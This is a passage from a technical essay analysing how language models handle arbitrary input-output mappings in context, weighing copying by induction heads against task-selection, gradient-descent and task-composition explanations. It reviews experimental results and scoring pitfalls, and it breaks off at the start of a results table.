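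Token boundaries may also explain a surprising result in *ICLEval*. In one task, a random string such as "521351caba13f591" appears in a text, and the prompt ends with its first half. TinyLlama, with 1.1 billion parameters, completed 89% of the strings correctly, while LLaMA-3-70B completed only 64%. Chen and colleagues attribute the scores mainly to the tokenizers. When the halfway point falls inside a token, the prompt ends with different tokens from those in the full string, so a model that matches tokens has trouble finding the earlier copy. The larger model is surely not worse at copying in general, since it scored 91% on the dictionary task.

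### Chat templates

Instruction-tuned models normally receive text inside a chat template, which adds special markers at the start and end of each turn. Su and colleagues put the demonstrations and the question together in one user message, as a person might. Chen and colleagues left the template out, even for chat models. Each pair could also be a separate exchange, in which the user gives the input and the model gives the output.

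A chat template puts markers between the query and the answer, which complicates lookup just as an arrow or a colon does. A chat model may also begin with a phrase like "The answer is", which counts as wrong if the scorer checks only the first token. A comparison between a base model and its chat version should therefore include both models without a template, and the chat version with one.

### Longer outputs

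Small error rates add up when outputs have several tokens. If a model copies each token correctly 95% of the time and the errors are independent, it will get a ten-token output completely right only about 60% of the time.

With longer outputs, the two scoring rules also become harder to compare, because free scoring can succeed where restricted scoring fails. Suppose the right output is "red lamp" and another candidate is "blue chair". The model assigns "red" a probability of 0.5 and then "lamp" 0.4, so "red lamp" has a probability of 0.20. It assigns "blue" 0.4 and then "chair" 0.9, so "blue chair" has a probability of 0.36. Restricted scoring picks "blue chair". But a model that writes greedily starts with "red", and if "lamp" is the most likely next token, it finishes with the right answer. Longer strings also tend to have lower total probabilities, which is a reason to give all outputs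 the same number of tokens.

If the prompt has already shown the whole input, the model can find where the matching output starts and copy from there. A new input made of familiar parts is much harder, because the model must work out which part of the output depends on which part of the input. For example, if "red dog" becomes "tor blik" and "red cat" becomes "maf blik", then "blik" must stand for "red", although it comes second. Researchers call this matching "alignment".

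Agarwal and Sarawagi (2025), in *The Missing Alignment Link of In-context Learning on Sequences*, tested alignment with a pair of artificial languages. The models learned consistently across all output positions only when the inputs were very short. Agarwal and Sarawagi attribute this to a failure to align input and output, which leaves the induction heads "incomplete". When they fine-tuned a model on prompts that contained examples, alignment emerged in the middle layers, even though the training data didn't mark which parts of the input and output corresponded. The induction heads in higher layers also abruptly became more complete. This method needed fewer training examples than ordinary fine-tuning and worked better on unfamiliar kinds of input.

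Their result supports the idea that a copying head can't retrieve the right piece of output until earlier layers have determined which piece of input to look for. It does not show that models fail at arbitrary mappings between long strings when the queried string has already appeared in the prompt, because that task doesn't require aligning parts of the input with parts of the output.

### Reasoning and tools

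A transformer that must answer immediately with a single token has to find the pair in one pass through its layers. If it may write first, each token it writes becomes input to the next pass. It can copy out the relevant part of the list, write that "science" goes with "window", and then copy the answer from that text. The score then reflects the whole procedure.

In *Prompt Repetition Improves Non-Reasoning LLMs*, Leviathan, Kalman and Matias (2025) gave models a list of 50 names and asked for the 25th. Gemini 2.0 Flash-Lite was right 21% of the time when the prompt contained the list and question once, and 97% when it contained them twice. With a single copy, the model processes the names before it reaches the question. Repetition lets it process each name again with the question and the full list already in context. Padding a single copy with dots to the same length didn't help.

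Across seven models and several benchmarks, repeating the prompt significantly improved 47 of 70 results and worsened none. When the models could reason step by step, it improved only 5 of 28 results and worsened one. Leviathan and colleagues expected this, because models often begin their reasoning by repeating parts of the prompt. In an arbitrary mapping task, repeating the list of pairs would also double the number of times each pair appears.

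*Copy Less, Ground More* (Fang, Shen and colleagues, 2026) measured such copying in seven reasoning models doing arithmetic with the relevant facts scattered through a long text. With 8,000-token prompts, 20% (Claude Opus 4.5) to 44% (Qwen3.5-9B) of the three-token sequences in the models' reasoning also occurred in the prompt. Some of this overlap is incidental, but Qwen3.5-9B also copied long passages. With 64,000-token prompts, more than half of the ten-token sequences in its reasoning came from the prompt.

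When DeepSeek-V3.2 answered correctly, it tended to have copied more of the relevant facts and less of everything else. Its accuracy collapsed when it copied very large amounts. In a short list, copying the one relevant pair practically solves the task, so a reasoning model's score may depend more on how it searches than on what it can retrieve in one pass.

Asking a model to reason before it answers can lower its score. In *The Curse of CoT*, Zheng, Chen and colleagues (2025) tested 16 models on nine sets of tasks in which the demonstrations follow a hidden rule. Direct answers were right 5 percentage points more often than answers given after written reasoning. Part of the cause seems to be that the reasoning puts text between the demonstrations and the answer. Accuracy also generally fell when the models had to recite Shakespeare sonnets or count down before answering, which added text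 but no reasoning.

The models' written reasoning was also a poor guide to how they reached their answers. On one dataset, they were right 17% of the time after reasoning, but in a separate test they both inferred and applied the rule in only 5% of cases. Zheng and colleagues infer that the models partly relied on the same implicit process they use when answering directly. An arbitrary mapping has no rule to discover, so this result doesn't predict that reasoning would hurt performance on one. It does suggest that a model's explanation is not enough to establish how it found a pair.

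Some models can't be cleanly compared with and without written reasoning. Zheng and colleagues left o1 and DeepSeek-R1 out of their main experiment because these models can't answer directly, and Urrutia and colleagues had to exclude two Claude models that kept writing out their reasoning. Scores for such models measure the model together with its written reasoning, and it helps to report how much text the model produced before answering.

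Tools change the task even more. A model that can run code could put the pairs in a table and look up the query with a short program. This would work as well for 10,000 pairs as for 14, if the model passes the list to the program correctly. The score would then measure whether the model recognises a lookup task and can write the program, and would provide almost no evidence about attention or interference. Results with direct answers, with reasoning and with tools therefore belong in separate columns.

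### A checklist for scoring

- Query some names that the prompt has never paired with anything, and draw their "right" answers at random from the listed outputs. Restricted accuracy should then be at chance, whatever the model prefers.
- Ask every query without demonstrations too, and score it among the same outputs. The average over many random functions should be close to chance, but on a single function with two names, luck alone can produce 0% or 100%.
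- Score the same responses under both rules, and report how often the model writes something that isn't in the list.
- Publish the score for each function as well as the average, which can hide complete failures.

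## What the results say about recognition, learning algorithms and copying

Li and colleagues designed their experiments to choose between theories of in-context learning. According to the task-selection hypothesis, a model learns a set of tasks in training, and demonstrations only show it which to perform. According to the meta-learning hypothesis, the model learns one or more learning algorithms in training and runs them on the demonstrations. Li and colleagues reject both and prefer a theory in which models combine familiar tasks.

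### Selecting a known task

Li and colleagues describe a model that has learned a task from demonstrations $d$ by the formula

$$p(r \mid d, p) \approx \sum_{\tau} \rho_\tau(r \mid p)\; p(\tau \mid d, p),$$

where $p$ in the conditions is the query and $r$ an output. Each task $\tau$ proposes outputs for the query, and its proposals count in proportion to how probable the task is, given the prompt. Under the task-selection hypothesis, these weights are reliable only for tasks that occurred in training.

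The argument against the hypothesis has three steps:

1. If models only select known tasks, they should score near chance on a task that never occurred in training.
2. A list that pairs class names with random tokens almost certainly never occurred in training.
3. LLaMA-2-70B scored far above chance on such lists, even with 14 names.

(Li and colleagues actually make this argument with response-altered tasks, but it works the same way here.)

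The second step is the weak one, because it depends on what counts as a task. Li and colleagues define a task as having outputs that depend only on the query, so their 500 functions are 500 different tasks. But one could also treat the whole list, including the query, as the input, which makes lookup a single task covering all 500 functions. The model has probably practised that task in training.

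Wang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Can In-Context Learning Really Generalize to Out-of-Distribution Tasks?*, showed how such practice could produce a general skill. They trained small transformers from scratch on a lookup task. Each input was one of five vectors from a table, and its output was the vector $s$ rows further down, where $s$ was constant within a prompt but varied between prompts. They trained one model on shifts from 50 to 150, another on 50 to 250 and a third on 50 to 450. All three did well on shifts from the narrowest range. On outputs outside all the training ranges, the models trained on more shifts did better. The model with the widest range also had the most attention heads that attended to what followed an earlier copy of the current token.

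Wang and colleagues then gave Llama 3 8B a mapping with an unfamiliar rule. Each input was a token, and its correct label, one of ten, depended on a random weighting of the first 30 of the 4,096 numbers in the token's embedding (the vector that represents it at the model's input). Accuracy stayed near chance (10%) even with about 1,000 demonstrations. The model did much better when a prompt repeated ten such pairs 20 times, which let it retrieve the label. They conclude that real models are better at retrieval than at learning new input-output relations.

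This supports the objection, but the two tests also differ in ways other than whether the model can retrieve the answer. The repeated pairs always came in the same order, so the model could continue a long repeated sequence, which is easier than finding one pair in a shuffled list. The unfamiliar rule is also extreme, since it depends on numbers with no obvious meaning in language. To check that the rule was learnable, Wang and colleagues trained a small transformer on the task, and it succeeded. But they gave that model vectors of only 20 numbers, so it didn't have to ignore thousands of irrelevant ones.

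Wang and colleagues explain success with arbitrary labels for real sentences as "predict-then-retrieve", in which the model uses a familiar distinction to find a similar demonstration and then copies its label. In an artificial version of the task, they trained models on linear rules with varying labels. More varied labels helped the models handle new labels when the test rule was linear, but not when it was quadratic. They also tested a language model on sentences that could be sorted by sentiment, topic or location, with "RqF", "IwZ" and "SdK" as labels. With more demonstrations, its answers increasingly followed the distinction used in the prompt. The model seems to have selected a known distinction and looked up new names for the classes, so recognition and lookup can both contribute to one answer.

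Selection can fail even when both parts of a task are familiar. When the demonstrations paired words with their translations or antonyms spelled backwards, Llama 3 8B reversed the query itself more often than it reversed the query's translation or antonym, although it rarely did either.

Wang and colleagues also analyse selection mathematically for models trained on a mixture of linear regression tasks. If tasks $\alpha$ and $\beta$ have weights $\pi_\alpha$ and $\pi_\beta$ before the demonstrations, the ratio of their weights afterwards is

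$$\frac{\tilde\pi_\alpha}{\tilde\pi_\beta} = \frac{\pi_\alpha}{\pi_\beta}\, e^{\Psi_\mu + \Psi_w}.$$

The term $\Psi_\mu$ favours the task whose training inputs look more like those in the prompt, and $\Psi_w$, under some assumptions, favours the task with the smaller error on the demonstrations. If language models choose between procedures in a similar way, they should use lookup for an arbitrary mapping, because lookup fits a list of repeated pairs perfectly.

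But defenders of task selection can go too far in this direction. Kossen and colleagues' models learned to tell which of two researchers had written a private message. Wang and colleagues reply that the training text may have included other authorship tasks. It may have, but if every task that resembles one in the training data counts as known, hardly any result could refute the hypothesis. Models' success on arbitrary mappings refutes a narrow version, in which a model chooses from a fixed set of particular mappings. It doesn't rule out a version in which the model chooses between general procedures, including lookup.

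### Gradient descent on a linear model

Gradient descent is the standard way to train a neural network: measure the error on some examples, then change the weights slightly in the direction that reduces it. Several theorists have proposed that transformers do something equivalent inside a single pass through a prompt, without changing their own weights. Take a linear model $\hat y = Wx$ with $W = 0$ at the start. One step of gradient descent on $N$ demonstrations, with squared error and step size $\eta$, gives

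$$W = \frac{\eta}{N}\sum_i y_i x_i^\top, \qquad \hat y = \frac{\eta}{N}\sum_i y_i\,(x_i \cdot x).$$

Dong and colleagues' simplified attention layer computes the same sum, apart from the constant. *Learning without training* (2025) still calls implicit gradient descent a prominent hypothesis in its related-work section.

Li and colleagues tested it by fitting a linear regression to the same kind of lists they gave LLaMA-2-70B. They replaced every token with its embedding, stacked the 32 inputs in a matrix $P$ and the outputs in a matrix $R$, and used gradient descent to find the $W$ that minimises $\lVert R - PW \rVert^2$. To answer a query, they multiplied its embedding by $W$ and chose the output whose embedding had the largest dot product with the result. They trained the regression for 80 epochs, one for each layer of LLaMA-2-70B.

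| Source of the names | Regression, F1-macro | LLaMA-2-70B, F1-macro | Correlation over 500 functions |
|---|---|---|---|
| CR and SST-2 | 100.0 ± 0.0 | 92.7 ± 15.2 | not computable |
| AG News | 100.0 ± 0.0 | 93.8 ± 10.8 | not computable |
| DBpedia | 99.9 ± 0.8 | 59.8 ± 19.7 | −0.02 (p = 0.59) |

They reason that if LLaMA 2 were running this algorithm, it should do badly on the same functions as the regression. The scores don't correlate, so LLaMA 2 is probably doing something else.

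The problem is that almost nothing was hard for the regression. Its matrix has about 67 million adjustable numbers and has to map at most 14 different inputs to their outputs. If the input embeddings are linearly independent, some $W$ does this exactly, whatever the outputs are. Errors can then arise only in the last step, when another output's embedding is so long that its dot product with the prediction exceeds the correct output's.

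A correlation is the covariance of two scores divided by both standard deviations, so it is undefined for the top two rows, where the regression's standard deviation is zero. For DBpedia, the regression would have a mean of 99.9 and a standard deviation of 0.8 if it scored 100% on 492 functions and about 93.5% on the other eight. If that is roughly right, the reported correlation amounts to a comparison between LLaMA 2's average on those eight functions and its average on the rest. Since LLaMA 2's scores have a standard deviation of 19.7, its average on eight functions has a standard error of about 7 points. For the correlation to be significant at the usual 5% level, LLaMA 2 would have needed to score about 14 points lower on those eight than on the rest, though the regression scored only 6.5 points lower on them. A null result was therefore likely even if the two methods shared some difficulties.

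The averages are better evidence. A model that carried out this regression to the end would have scored nearly 100% on DBpedia, and LLaMA 2 scored 59.8%. This rules out the exact procedure, but not a shorter or cruder one. A single step of gradient descent, for example, can get rare pairs wrong. Suppose all embeddings have length 1, the outputs are perpendicular, and the inputs "school" and "village" have a dot product of 0.4. If "school" appears once and "village" three times, the query "school" gives its own output a score of 1 and the output of "village" a score of 3 × 0.4 = 1.2, so the answer is wrong. Li and colleagues chose the learning rate that worked best, which is reasonable for showing that the task is learnable but leaves few errors to compare with the language model's. Stopping the regression when it makes about as many errors as the language model, and then checking whether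 they miss the same queries, would be more informative.

*Do pretrained Transformers Learn In-Context by Gradient Descent?* (Shen, Mishra and Khashabi, 2023) provides stronger evidence. It distinguishes the claim that some transformer weights implement gradient descent from the claim that ordinary training on text produces such weights. Theorists had supported the first claim with weights built by hand or with models trained specifically on lists of examples. In one construction, more than 99.99% of the entries in two of the main matrices would be zero at LLaMA's size, whereas real LLaMA matrices are much less sparse. The construction also needs a matrix that changes with the number of demonstrations.

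Gradient descent on a whole batch averages over the examples, so their order makes no difference. But when Shen and colleagues put eight AG News demonstrations into ten different orders, LLaMA-7B's output probabilities changed. This result, their simplest empirical argument, counts against an exact equivalence between in-context learning and gradient descent. A model could still approximate gradient descent while giving recent examples more weight, and Shen and colleagues call the equivalence an open hypothesis.

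Transformers trained on regression problems can learn to behave like a regression. Wang and colleagues trained one on linear functions of 20 variables and tested it on quadratic ones. Given enough examples, its errors approached those of a linear model fitted by gradient descent. They also peaked at exactly 20 examples, a known peculiarity of linear regression. Such a specific similarity is more convincing than a correlation between total scores, but nobody seems to have looked for one in LLaMA 2's errors on arbitrary mappings.

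Even a decisive result against gradient descent would not rule out other learning algorithms. Li and colleagues admit that they can't know in advance which algorithm a model might have learned, and they rely partly on the near-chance scores on prompt-altered tasks, which would be hard to explain if the model were a general learner. But lookup is itself a simple learning algorithm. It amounts to nearest-neighbour classification, which stores the examples and answers a query with the output of the most similar one. So a model that looks up a pair can be described either as selecting a known task or as applying a learned algorithm. The two descriptions lead to different predictions only for new queries, which an arbitrary mapping task doesn't have.

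### Copying any token

Li and colleagues argue from the uneven scores that induction heads can't copy every pattern if some random functions are harder than others. This follows only if copying always outweighs everything else in the model, which *In-context Learning and Induction Heads* (Olsson, Elhage and colleagues, 2022) doesn't claim. By that paper's definition, an induction head only has to raise the score of the token it copies, so another token can still score higher.

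A small calculation shows how much unevenness this allows. Suppose a mapping has two names with outputs $a$ and $b$. The model prefers $a$ by $\beta$ in log-odds for both queries, and copying always adds the same amount $\delta$ in favour of the right output. If $|\beta| < \delta$, both answers are right and the score is 100%. Otherwise the model always gives the same output, and its F1-macro is 33%. If 11% of functions fail in this way, then

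$$\text{mean} = 0.89 \times 100 + 0.11 \times 33.3 \approx 92.7,$$

$$\text{standard deviation} = 66.7\sqrt{0.11 \times 0.89} \approx 21.$$

The mean matches LLaMA 2's, and the spread is larger than the 15.2 points that Li and colleagues measured. Copying that works equally well on all tokens could therefore produce even more uneven scores than they found. (If the preferences follow a normal distribution, $\delta$ would be about 1.6 times their standard deviation.)

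Something like this seems to happen with word labels, since the preference that comes from the words' meanings lies outside the copying circuit that Gao and Gao traced. Bayat Makou and colleagues found that rare and common tokens share most of a copying circuit, which suggests the same thing.

But copying could also be weaker for some tokens than for others, which would fit the low accuracy that Niu and colleagues found on rare tokens. Swapping the outputs between inputs, as described earlier, would distinguish between the explanations because it measures $\delta$ for each pair of outputs. If $\delta$ is nearly constant while $\beta$ varies, the copying is general and the preferences cause the errors. If $\delta$ varies widely, Li and colleagues are essentially right, although their scores alone couldn't show it.

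Olsson and colleagues' examples suggest some variation between heads. In a model with 13 billion parameters, a head that copies text literally scored 0.89 on their measure of copying, while one that helps with translation scored only 0.20, although it was slightly better at finding the earlier match. A third head, though defined by literal copying, worked on lines such as "March snake: 0" and "blue cherry: 3", where the number depends on whether the first word is a month or a colour and whether the second is an animal or a fruit. It put about 65% of its attention on earlier lines of the right type.

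### Lookup and ordinary in-context learning

Olsson and colleagues hypothesized more broadly that induction heads account for most in-context learning in large models. They showed that removing these heads from small attention-only models eliminated nearly all in-context learning, but their evidence for large models was correlational. If the hypothesis is right, performance on an arbitrary mapping task would be a good predictor of how well a model learns other tasks from a prompt.

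Which attention heads matter most for in-context learning depends on how it is measured. Olsson and colleagues measured how much better a model predicts the 500th token of a text than the 50th. In *Which Attention Heads Matter for In-Context Learning?*, Yin and Steinhardt (2025) compared this measure with accuracy on tasks with ten demonstrations, using 12 models of 70 million to 7 billion parameters. They switched off either induction heads or the heads that produce function vectors, the task summaries described earlier. Switching off the function vector heads reduced accuracy much more, especially in larger models. In most models, Olsson and colleagues' measure depended more on induction heads.

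An earlier experiment seems to contradict this. Crosbie and Shutova (2024), in *Induction Heads as an Essential Mechanism for Pattern Matching in In-context Learning*, switched off a few induction heads in Llama 3 8B and the 20-billion-parameter InternLM2. Performance on abstract patterns fell by up to about 32%, close to guessing, and the demonstrations barely helped on ordinary language tasks. Yin and Steinhardt explain this by saying that some heads act as both induction heads and function vector heads. When they switched off induction heads but spared the top 2% of function vector heads, models with more than a billion parameters did about as well as when random heads were switched off.

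Induction may still matter during training. Many function vector heads began as induction heads, and none developed in the other direction, so Yin and Steinhardt speculate that induction, the simpler mechanism, helps a model learn the more complex one.

#### Training a model not to copy

Şahin, Feucht and colleagues (2025), in *In-Context Learning Without Copying*, tested whether a model needs that first step. They trained two models, each with a billion parameters, on the same text. For one, called Hapax, they ignored the prediction error on any token that completed a pair of tokens already seen in the same passage. If "public static" had occurred before, for example, they ignored the error in predicting "static" after a later "public". Those tokens stayed in the model's input, but training never rewarded it for copying them. This removed 31.7% of the tokens from its training signal.

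Hapax was much worse at copying than the ordinary model. Its accuracy at repeating random sequences was 66% lower. Only one of its 128 attention heads ever became a strong match-finder, compared with 12 in the ordinary model. On 28 tasks where the answer is always in the query or its accompanying text, Hapax was significantly worse on 23 and better on one. When asked to pick the first of five words, it was right 17.1% of the time, compared with 95.6% for the ordinary model.

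Şahin and colleagues also used 34 tasks that normally require a new answer, such as giving a country's capital, with five demonstrations each. Some of these tasks have few possible answers, so the right one often appeared in the demonstrations by chance. They therefore repeated the test with the right answer kept out.

| Task | Ordinary model | Hapax | Ordinary model, answer kept out | Hapax, answer kept out |
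|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average of 34 tasks | 20.6% | 19.5% | 15.1% | 22.1% |
| Present to past tense | 55.3% | 78.2% | 55.3% | 78.2% |
| Country to capital | 29.6% | 42.3% | 30.7% | 42.3% |
| Sentiment | 64.6% | 17.4% | 2.7% | 36.8% |
| AG News | 32.7% | 5.6% | 0.3% | 7.4% |

The average score hardly changed in the standard test, and Hapax did better on 13 of the 22 tasks with significant differences. So a model can learn to translate or inflect words from demonstrations with very little copying. But Hapax did far worse on classification, the kind of task researchers have used most often to study in-context learning. The right answer in classification is usually a label that has already appeared after the same word or colon, and Hapax's training never rewarded that kind of repetition.

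Hapax had also learned to avoid repetition, as its declining accuracy on repeated natural text shows. The last two columns are therefore hard to interpret, because when the right answer is missing from the demonstrations, a model that avoids copying has an advantage even if it has learned nothing about the task. In a two-class sentiment task, for example, all five demonstrations then carry the wrong label, so a model that copies will nearly always be wrong. The past-tense and capitals tasks are better evidence, because their answers rarely appear in the demonstrations.

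A stricter version of the training also ignored errors on near-repetitions, such as the same word with and without a space in front. It lowered accuracy on random repetition by 89% and halved the average on the 34 tasks, to 10.9%. These abilities could need some copying, or the model could have learned less because the stricter version removed 52.5% of the tokens from the training signal. In a control for the milder version, Şahin and colleagues ignored the same share of tokens at random, and after 5,000 steps the model predicted text almost as well as the ordinary one. Their paper reports no such control for the stricter version. Most of their results also come from models with a billion parameters and low scores on many tasks.

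Since the answer to an arbitrary mapping task is always in the prompt, a high score should reflect how well a model can reuse labels and extract answers from a text more than how well it can produce a new translation or past tense. Yang and colleagues' measurements suggest a further limit for classification. In their models, the top 10% of induction heads ranked on average around the top 20% for recognising the possible labels, but only around the top 50% for choosing the right one.

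## Whether arbitrary mappings are learned by combining familiar ones

After rejecting task selection and meta-learning, Li and colleagues propose the structured task hypothesis. Under this hypothesis, a model learns a set of tasks in training. It then uses the demonstrations in a prompt to choose a sequence of these tasks, and answers the query by carrying them out one after another. The sequence may be new to the model even though it learned each task in training.

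Their definition of composition covers tasks with several acceptable outputs. If $\tau_2$ comes first and $\tau_1$ second, then

$$\rho_{\tau_1 \circ \tau_2}(r \mid p) = \sum_{\tilde r} \rho_{\tau_1}(r \mid \tilde r)\,\rho_{\tau_2}(\tilde r \mid p),$$

where $p$ is the input, $\tilde r$ an intermediate result and $r$ the final output. For example, let $\tau_2$ classify a review and let $\tau_1$ rename "positive" as "por" and "negative" as "Ne". If the first task gives "positive" a probability of 0.9, the composition gives "por" a probability of 0.9. A response-altered task is therefore always a composition on paper, $\tau_g \circ \tau$.

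The hypothesis makes two claims about such a task. The first is that the model classifies the review and then renames the class, which is plausible and close to the "predict-then-retrieve" explanation discussed earlier. The second is that the renaming $g$ is itself a chain of familiar tasks. Only the second claim concerns arbitrary mappings, and Li and colleagues need it because a random $g$ almost certainly never occurred in training. Later descriptions tend to omit the second claim. *The Inherent Limits of Pretrained LLMs* (2025), for instance, cites the hypothesis only for the idea that in-context learning can solve tasks absent from the training data.

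Tong, Zeng and Zhang (2026) treat a similar idea mathematically in *Out of Support, Not Out of Reach*. If a model chooses among tasks by weighing evidence, and a task starts with zero probability, no number of demonstrations can make the model select it. The model can still carry out the task by following a plan made of subtasks it knows, and the final error is at most the sum of the errors of the steps. But they take the plan as given, whereas in Li and colleagues' experiments the model would have to find it from the demonstrations.

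### Two scores that rise and fall together

If a model solves a response-altered task by applying $g$ to a class name, it should do badly on that task whenever it does badly on $g$ alone. Li and colleagues compared scores on the task with scores on $g$ alone for 500 random functions on Customer Reviews, SST-2 and AG News. The Pearson correlations were 0.34–0.42 and the Spearman correlations, which compare only rankings, were 0.35–0.51, all statistically significant.

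Scores on the two tests could be correlated without any composition, simply because some tokens are hard to produce. The model chooses among the same outputs in both tests, so an output with a very high or very low prior can hurt both scores. Even a model that just copied the label of the most similar earlier review, without ever representing the word "positive", would show some correlation.

One could check this by pairing the same outputs with unrelated inputs, such as "table" and "chair". If scores on those pairs predict the response-altered scores as well as scores with the real class names do, the correlation comes from the outputs. If scores with the real class names are better predictors, something about the particular mapping transfers.

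The correlation is also weaker than a strict version of the hypothesis implies. Suppose there are two classes, the model classifies a share $c$ of reviews correctly, and it renames a share $m$ of classes correctly. If the errors are independent, the accuracy on the response-altered task is

$$cm + (1-c)(1-m),$$

because two errors cancel out. With $c = 0.95$, each extra point on the mapping alone adds 0.9 points to the combined task. Sampling noise of two or three points would hardly disturb this relation when the mapping scores vary as widely as they did, so the correlation should be close to 1. Squaring the Pearson figures shows that the mapping scores account for only 12–18% of the variation. The renaming step, if there is one, probably works differently after a full review than after a bare class name.

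### Synonyms, keywords and antonyms

Li and colleagues also replaced the random functions with what they call natural ones, which pair each class name with a synonym, an antonym or a keyword from its subject. They collected ten candidates for each name and built 500 functions of each kind by sampling from these lists. LLaMA-2-70B got the following F1-macro scores.

| Mapping | Two names | AG News, 4 names | DBpedia, 14 names |
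|---|---|---|---|
| Random tokens | 93.2 ± 13.6 | 93.8 ± 10.8 | 59.8 ± 19.7 |
| Antonyms | 97.0 ± 8.5 | 99.9 ± 0.3 | 84.5 ± 20.5 |
| Keywords | 100.0 ± 0.0 | 100.0 ± 0.0 | 93.3 ± 4.9 |
| Synonyms | 100.0 ± 0.1 | 100.0 ± 0.0 | 95.8 ± 1.7 |

Familiar relations clearly help, as the hypothesis predicts. But each of these functions is a single familiar step, so the result fits task selection equally well. It also fits a simpler explanation, that the model prefers related words. If the outputs include "firm", "car", "painter" and "university", a model can pick "university" for "school" without using the demonstrations. Li and colleagues don't report scores without demonstrations, which would show how much of the 95.8% comes from this preference.

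(The synonyms are loose, too. Those for "player" include "golf" and "sail", and "edition" is on the lists for both "book" and "album".)

The antonyms are the most informative of the three. When "positive" is mapped to "bad" and "negative" to "good", similarity of meaning favours the wrong answer, yet the model scored 97.0% on two names. It must have used either the demonstrated pairs or its knowledge of opposites. The DBpedia antonyms are harder to interpret, since a word like "album" has no obvious opposite. They may have an advantage over random tokens partly because the outputs are ordinary words.

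A shuffled version would separate the effect of the relation from that of the words. It would assign the 14 synonyms to the wrong names, so that "company" goes with "painter" and "artist" with "firm". If the score stays near 96%, the random tokens were hard because of the kind of tokens they were. A score near 60% would mean that the relation mattered, and a score well below 60% would mean that the old associations were interfering.

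### Chains of synonyms

None of this explains how a random mapping could be a composition of familiar tasks, and Li and colleagues admit that they can't show how to build one that way. As a tentative explanation, they offer a way to build functions that look arbitrary by chaining synonyms. "Company" is a synonym of "firm", which as an adjective is a synonym of "adamant", so two familiar steps connect "company" with "adamant". At each further step, they kept only words they couldn't reach in fewer steps, and eventually they paired "positive" with "tang" and "negative" with "or".

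LLaMA-2-70B still scored above 90% on these two-name functions, but it also scored about 93% on random tokens with the same names, so the high score isn't evidence that the chain helped.

A mapping between any two ordinary words would probably also count as a composition of familiar ones. The review *Statistical mechanics of complex networks* describes a synonym network of 23,279 words from the Merriam-Webster dictionary. Of these, 22,311 form a single connected cluster, in which two words are on average 4.5 steps apart. *Topology of the conceptual network of language* (2002) likewise found very short paths between words in a thesaurus. Word associations are at least as well connected. *The large-scale structure of semantic networks* reports that at most five steps separate any two of about 5,000 words.

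A mapping must send all its inputs to the right outputs at once, but this is only a small obstacle if each step can use a different synonym for each word, as Li and colleagues' functions do. If chains can be any length, nearly every mapping between dictionary words can be built from synonym steps, so success on such a mapping couldn't count against the hypothesis that arbitrary mappings are learned by combining familiar ones.

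Tokens that aren't words are an exception, because a word fragment or a single Cyrillic letter has no synonyms. If half of LLaMA 2's vocabulary were like this, three quarters of the random two-name functions would include at least one such token. The model must have scored near the top on most of those functions, so it would have to be handling many of them in some other way. One could add other familiar tasks to the list, such as completing a word from its first letters, but every addition makes the hypothesis harder to refute.

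It would be a stronger hypothesis with a fixed list of tasks and a limit on the number of steps. A million tasks in chains of up to ten steps give about $10^{60}$ compositions. With about $10^{63}$ possible mappings for 14 names, fewer than one in a thousand could be built exactly. (The scoring asks for less. Matching 14 given outputs to 14 names can be done in about $10^{11}$ ways, and chains of two steps would be numerous enough for that.)

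Li and colleagues also cite the fall in scores as the number of synonym steps grew. More steps should be harder if the model carries them out. But their diagram of the synonyms shows that the words also become less related to the starting word, so a bias toward related words would produce the same decline. Comparing pairs that are equally similar in meaning but a different number of steps apart would distinguish the two explanations.

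A more basic difficulty with a truly random mapping is that the other pairs can't help the model choose a chain for the queried pair. To connect "elephant" with "carpet" through familiar relations, the model would first have to find "carpet" in the prompt, then find a chain that leads there, and then follow that chain back to "carpet". Copying "carpet" directly gives the same answer with much less computation.

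### When models really do combine steps

A task can be described as a composition of steps even if the model doesn't compute it that way. *How Do Language Models Compose Functions?* (Khandelwal and Pavlick, 2025) tested this with 18 two-step tasks, each demonstrated by ten examples, such as translating a word's antonym into Spanish or finding the birth year of a film's director. It used the logit lens to look for the intermediate result in the layers of a 3-billion-parameter Llama 3.

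In the antonym task, the English antonym appeared clearly before the Spanish answer. In the film task, the model often gave the right year with no detectable trace of the director. Such direct answers were more common when a single fixed shift could map the input vectors to the answer vectors ($r^2 = 0.65$ across tasks). The logit lens can miss information, so the lack of a trace doesn't prove that the model skipped the intermediate step. Still, the model seems to have handled the two tasks differently, even though they have the same formal structure.

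Being able to do both steps did not guarantee success at combining them either. Depending on the task, the same model failed on 20–100% of the examples for which it could do each step separately. On a sample of four tasks, the failure rate was still 39% for the largest Llama 3 (405 billion parameters) and 18% for o4-mini, which could reason before answering. The claim that models combine familiar tasks therefore needs checking for each combination.

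Ye, Jia and Ren (2025), in *Function Induction and Task Generalization*, provide better evidence that a model can attach a new step to a familiar task. Their prompts contain sums whose answers are all one too high, such as "1+1=3" and "2+2=5". In the main accuracy test, they kept the right answer to the final sum out of the earlier answers, so the model couldn't copy it. All six models they tested, with 7 to 14 billion parameters, learned to add the extra one to some extent, and the best were nearly perfect after eight examples.

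Ye and colleagues then traced the extra step in Gemma 2 9B to six attention heads in the later layers. The model seems to compute the ordinary sum first, and these heads then shift it by one. When the researchers replaced the heads' outputs with those from a prompt of correct sums, accuracy on the altered task dropped from 86% to zero, and the model gave the ordinary sum every time. Replacing the outputs of six random heads had little effect.

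The same heads also mattered when the prompt shifted multiple-choice answers by one letter, from A to B and so on, which is a response-altered task where the renaming follows a rule. Without the heads, accuracy fell substantially but not to zero, so other parts of the model must contribute. Addition in base 8 was much harder for the model, which has to adjust some sums and leave others alone. It correctly adjusted only about 15% of the sums that needed it.

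These experiments support the first claim of the structured task hypothesis, that a model can do a familiar task and then change the result as the prompt requires. They don't support the second, because adding one is a familiar rule that applies to every number. An arbitrary mapping has no such rule for the heads to carry over from one example to the next.

### Copying or composing made-up words

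Copying and composing lead to the same answer in most tests, but Yang, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *From Copying to Composition*, designed one where the answers differ. A prompt, shortened here, defines endings for four words and then combines them.

```
small dap = dap-il
big trum = trum-or
one fen = fen-um
many pab = pab-nak
small one gib = gib-il-um
small many vok = vok-il-nak
big one zud = zud-or-um
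big many wug =
```

The right answer is "wug-or-nak", which joins the endings for "big" and "many". The most similar example is "big one", and a model that copies both endings from that example will answer "wug-or-um". Each prompt has new words and endings, so the model can't have memorized them in training.

Yang and colleagues compared the probabilities that 17 models with up to 13 billion parameters assigned to these two answers. Six models assigned much more probability to the copied answer, eight assigned much more to the right one, and three were in between. The table gives the copied answer's share of the two answers' combined probability, how often the right form ranked first among four candidates, and how often the model generated it without being given any candidates.

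| Model | Share for the copied answer | Right form ranked first | Right form written |
|---|---|---|---|
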